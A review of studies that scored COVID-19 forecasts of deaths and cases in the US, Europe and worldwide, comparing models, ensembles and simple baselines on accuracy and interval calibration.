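*Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts* (Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues, 2020) evaluated the eight teams that sent the CDC forecasts of US deaths every week from 18 May to 24 August 2020. It compared their forecasts with those from a quadratic curve fitted to the last five weekly totals. One week ahead, no team beat the curve, and several were significantly worse. Three and four weeks ahead, some teams beat it, and the ensemble was among the best. With 15 forecasts per horizon, the test could detect only large differences.

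Cramer and colleagues had much more data. They scored 28 models on weekly deaths in the US states from late April 2020 to late October 2021. Eighteen, including the hub's ensemble, had a relative WIS below 1, which means they beat the baseline. Leaving out the ensemble and the baseline itself, 17 of the other 26 models beat the baseline, three of them by only 1% or 2%.

| Model | Relative WIS | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
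|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 53% | 90% |
| University of Massachusetts | 0.63 | 56% | 93% |
| IHME | 0.79 | 25% | 59% |
| Los Alamos | 0.85 | 38% | 83% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |
| COVID-19 Simulator | 1.02 | 11% | 34% |

The COVID-19 Simulator produced the Georgia projection of 23,000 deaths, and IHME's model replaced its earlier bell curve. IHME's model beat the baseline by 21%, but 41% of outcomes fell outside its 95% intervals. A hospital that plans for the top of a model's range can therefore be misled even if the model beats a naive forecast.

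Forecasts made four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than those made one week ahead. But the baseline's error grew faster, so 19 models beat it at four weeks, compared with 11 at one week. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their errors at that range were 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. Cramer and colleagues attribute most of that increase to forecasts that were too low. Their explanation of the score mixes up the names for forecasts that are too high and too low, so this claim needs other evidence. Their plots of individual waves provide some support, showing that models forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling.

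Another evaluation covered the whole world, with forecasts up to twelve weeks ahead. Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021) screened 386 models in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*. They kept the seven that forecast deaths at least four weeks ahead in at least five countries and had published dated copies of their old forecasts.

For forecasts made in October 2020, the median absolute percentage error in cumulative deaths was 1.0% after one week and 26.9% after twelve. At twelve weeks, the best models missed by about 24% and the worst by 36%. As with cumulative cases, these errors look small because the total includes deaths from before the forecast was made. The world's count rose from about 1.1 million in mid-October to about 1.9 million twelve weeks later, so a forecast of no further deaths would have been about 42% too low. The comparison is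 rough, since the 26.9% is a median over countries and US states, but it suggests that the models had limited skill. Many didn't allow for winter and forecast flat or falling deaths in the Northern Hemisphere, where deaths then surged. In eastern Europe and central Asia, the error was already 29.8% after six weeks.

The timing of peaks was harder to forecast. For forecasts made 7 to 13 days before deaths peaked, the median error in the date was 8 days. Simply forecasting each day that deaths were peaking that day would have produced errors of 7 to 13 days, so the models did barely better. For forecasts made eight weeks ahead, the median error was 29 days.

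Friedman and colleagues work at IHME or with its researchers, and IHME's model was one of the seven models. It came second at twelve weeks, just behind a model from the University of Southern California. The team published its data and code, so others can check the ranking.

### Forecasts of cases

Case forecasts did worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, scored about 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams had sent to the US hub between late July 2020 and December 2021. Of these, 9.4 million were for counties. Only 7 of 22 models beat the baseline for the states, and 11 did for the country as a whole, so the results don't support the statement in their abstract that most case forecasts beat it.

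The intervals were much too narrow. No model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic scale, and some models' 95% intervals contained as few as 23%. The errors were concentrated in the weeks when forecasts would have been most useful, during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, when the 95% intervals contained fewer than half of outcomes. In November 2020, this was true even of the ensemble's one-week forecasts for the states.

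Lopez and colleagues also checked whether forecasts got the direction right. They counted a forecast as predicting a rise if its whole 50% interval lay above the latest count. Teams most often predicted a rise for weeks that turned out to be peaks, expecting growth to continue. Many teams forecast too few cases during growth phases and too many during declines. The baseline, which never predicts a change, beat most of them in both phases because its intervals were wider.

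One model, LNQ-ens1, had 95% intervals that contained at least 90% of outcomes at every scale. It combined three machine-learning models with weights that the team adjusted by hand each week. But the team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, so its record doesn't cover two of the three hardest periods. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, reported cases fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval in most places at all four horizons.

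*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) is a stricter but shorter test. The researchers registered their evaluation rules on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts, so they could not choose the measures or the period after seeing the results. Thirteen teams submitted forecasts for ten weeks, while both countries tightened restrictions against a second wave. The table shows the median ensemble's WIS divided by that of a baseline that repeated the previous week's count.

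| | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, Germany | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Cases, Poland | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Deaths, Germany | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Deaths, Poland | 0.54 | 0.55 |

For cases, the ensemble's advantage shrank quickly as the forecast horizon lengthened, and in Germany it was almost gone after two weeks. Few models meaningfully beat the baseline on cases beyond one or two weeks. For deaths, the ensemble and several models stayed ahead of the baseline for three or four weeks.

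On 19 October, the teams' forecasts for Germany ranged from a return to earlier, lower case numbers to exponential growth. Cases did grow, but they levelled off in early November after a partial lockdown and a change in testing. Most models missed this turn and predicted too many cases. A baseline that always predicts a plateau did well because German cases were level for about half of the study.

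Polish authorities added 22,000 old cases to the record on 24 November. Only two teams, both Polish, allowed for this. Similarly, forecasters outside China could not have anticipated Hubei's new case definition.

The follow-up, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, covers January to April 2021, when restrictions were fairly stable. Many models beat the baseline in forecasts up to four weeks ahead, but the teams still struggled to predict the March rebound caused by the more contagious Alpha variant.

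### Why deaths were easier

Deaths occur on average about 19 days after infection, so most of the people who will die in the next week have already caught the virus, and many have already been counted as cases. In the US death evaluation, 24 of the 28 models used case data. Case forecasters have no comparable early signal, because next week's cases depend largely on infections from the last few days. Lopez and colleagues note that data from internet searches, medical claims and online surveys improved case forecasts only modestly.

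Deaths also depend less on how many people get tested, which is why IHME had modelled them instead of cases. Death counts have their own errors, but they change more slowly than case counts.

The lag can't fully explain the advantage at four weeks, because many of the people who will die by then have not yet been infected. Part of the advantage comes from the baseline, which forecasts that deaths will stay level. Deaths tend to rise or fall smoothly for many weeks, so that forecast becomes steadily worse and easier to beat. German deaths rose throughout most of the ten-week study.

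Case data can mislead death forecasters too. In late November and December 2020, Germany's total cases had levelled off, and several models predicted that deaths would level off as well. But cases were still rising among the oldest people, who were the most likely to die, and most models did not separate age groups. They underestimated deaths for several weeks in a row.

### A kinder verdict from 81 countries

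In *Retrospective evaluation of real-time estimates of global COVID-19 transmission trends* (2023), Bhatia, Parag and colleagues, based mainly at Imperial College London, evaluated their own weekly forecasts of deaths in 81 countries from 8 March to 29 November 2020. The forecasts combined three models that estimate the current reproduction number and extend it forward. The team concluded that simple models can reliably capture the course of an epidemic in many countries.

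The 50% intervals contained 56.3% of outcomes one week ahead and 45.6% four weeks ahead, both close to the intended 50%. The US ensemble's 50% intervals for deaths similarly contained 53%, so the good calibration is believable, and much of the contrast with Lopez and colleagues comes from forecasting deaths rather than cases. Coverage can still average near 50% when intervals are too wide in some places and too narrow in others. It varied between countries and weeks with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at one week and 41 at four.

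Accuracy depended even more on how far ahead the forecast was. The mean relative error, the average miss divided by the number of deaths, was 0.4 one week ahead and 2.6 four weeks ahead. In about a third of cases, the four-week error was larger than the number of deaths. The measure averages over all the model's simulated futures, so it rises with uncertainty as well as with a wrong central estimate, and a few enormous forecasts raised it. Even so, these forecasts would not have been reliable for planning a month ahead.

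Bhatia and colleagues compared their one-week forecasts of deaths with the average of the previous ten days. Their model was closer in about three-quarters of the weeks when deaths were clearly growing or clearly declining. When growth was likely but not clear, the simple average was closer in 69% of weeks.

They also tested whether the four-week forecasts put an epidemic in the right category, such as "definitely growing" or "likely stable". The category matched in 28.9% of weeks. In most of the mismatches they examined, the forecast was less certain rather than opposite in direction, and they concluded that the forecasts were a useful guide to the trend. But they took the "correct" category from their own later estimates of the reproduction number, so the test mainly measures the model's consistency with itself.

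Bhatia and colleagues chose their measures afterwards and set no threshold in advance for what would count as good. Modellers also helped write the hub evaluations, but those scored dozens of competing teams in the same way, and the German and Polish rules were public beforehand. Evaluating their own forecasts probably affected how generously Bhatia and colleagues described their numbers, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

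### Why combining forecasts usually helps

Suppose five teams forecast 700, 900, 1,000, 1,300 and 6,000 cases, and 1,200 occur. The median forecast, 1,000, is the second closest. The mean is 1,980 because one extreme forecast pulls it up. A median ensemble is rarely among the worst forecasts, though it is seldom the best, and using it doesn't require knowing in advance which team to trust.

Cramer and colleagues found this pattern. The ensemble made the single best forecast less often than any other model, yet it was the only one that ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time and the only one that beat the baseline in every location. Its intervals also improved, because combining teams that disagree tends to give a wider range than a typical overconfident team would.

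The ensemble can't correct an error that most teams share. At the start of the Omicron wave almost everyone forecast too few cases, so the median was too low. In one week of December 2020, 15 of 26 models had better four-week death forecasts than the ensemble. Some individual models also did better over the whole ten weeks in Germany and Poland. For German cases, a model from Frankfurt and Jülich had a lower WIS than the ensemble at one and two weeks, and a panel of experts and laypeople who entered their forecasts on a website had a lower WIS only at two weeks. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues found that the panel adapted faster when the trend changed, possibly because its members had heard about the new restrictions before the data reflected them.

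Not every ensemble did well. One from a London team had a relative WIS of 3.17 for US deaths, the worst of the 28 models, although its 95% intervals contained 87% of outcomes. A few extremely bad forecasts could produce both results. *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health*, a 2025 review, concludes that ensembles are more consistent than single models but don't always beat the best one. It cites a US study of West Nile virus in which the historical average beat most models and the ensemble.

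### What this implies for the forecasts of early 2020

Most forecasts from early 2020 can't be given a full WIS because they were published with only one number or one interval, and often no dated copy. A rough version is possible when a paper gives a median and a 95% interval. Tandon and colleagues' forecast for India on 3 May, 30,990 cases with an interval of 24,252 to 37,728, scores about 7,200 against the reported 42,500. A forecast that simply repeated the last day's new cases each day would have scored about 7,100, even without an interval. By this measure, their ARIMA model did no better than that simple forecast.

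The earlier forecasts were probably less accurate than the hub forecasts. The hub teams had months of data, published intervals and got regular feedback, and most of them forecast no more than four weeks ahead. They still often failed to beat the baseline on cases. An early-2020 forecast of a case total two or three months away was much harder to get right. The US death evaluation also began too late to include the rise of the first wave in many states. Bhatia and colleagues' forecasts go back to March 2020, and they describe their four-week performance in that period as modest, with far too many deaths forecast for some countries.

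But some early forecasts were easier to make than the hub teams' forecasts during a growing wave. Roosa's team and Shang's team forecast cases in China when new cases were falling and strict controls were already in place, and those controls stayed. Their smaller errors are consistent with the hub teams' better results in Germany and Poland during the stable months of early 2021.

Like the ARIMA forecasts for India and Italy, hub forecasts were too low when numbers were rising and too high when they were falling, so ARIMA's straight lines can't be the only cause. Any model that mostly extends the current trend will lag when the trend changes. Only 3 of the 26 models in the US case evaluation, and 7 of the 28 in the death evaluation, assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period.

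### From cases to hospital admissions

After 2021, case counts became a less useful target for forecasts. Vaccination weakened the link between cases and severe illness, as Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues had expected, and people increasingly tested at home. When the CDC opened a new COVID-19 forecast hub in November 2024, it asked for forecasts of weekly hospital admissions instead of cases.

Researchers are still using the pandemic archives to work out how to run such hubs. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) used the European hub's forecasts for Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France from March 2021 to March 2022. They built ensembles from every combination of the available models that had enough forecasts in common, and compared them with an ensemble of all the models.

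Ensemble accuracy usually improved most as the number of models rose from two to four, then levelled off or improved slowly. With few exceptions, ensembles of at least four models beat the baseline. Larger ensembles also differed less from one another, so it mattered less which teams took part. Mixing different types of model, such as statistical and transmission models, gave no clear advantage.

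Using only the models that had recently been most accurate didn't reliably improve forecasts either. Becker and colleagues combined the best 3, 5, 8 or 10 models of the previous four weeks, with and without extra weight for the most accurate. These combinations did better than the full ensemble in some countries and worse in others. The German and Polish team had found the same when it weighted models by their past scores, and the weights changed considerably from week to week. A model that does well while cases rise may do badly when they start to fall, and four weeks of scores may all come from one phase.

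Becker and colleagues therefore advise hub organisers to recruit a moderate number of teams before trying to pick the best ones. They averaged scores over a year that included both the Delta and Omicron waves, so their results don't show whether a larger ensemble would have detected either turning point sooner.
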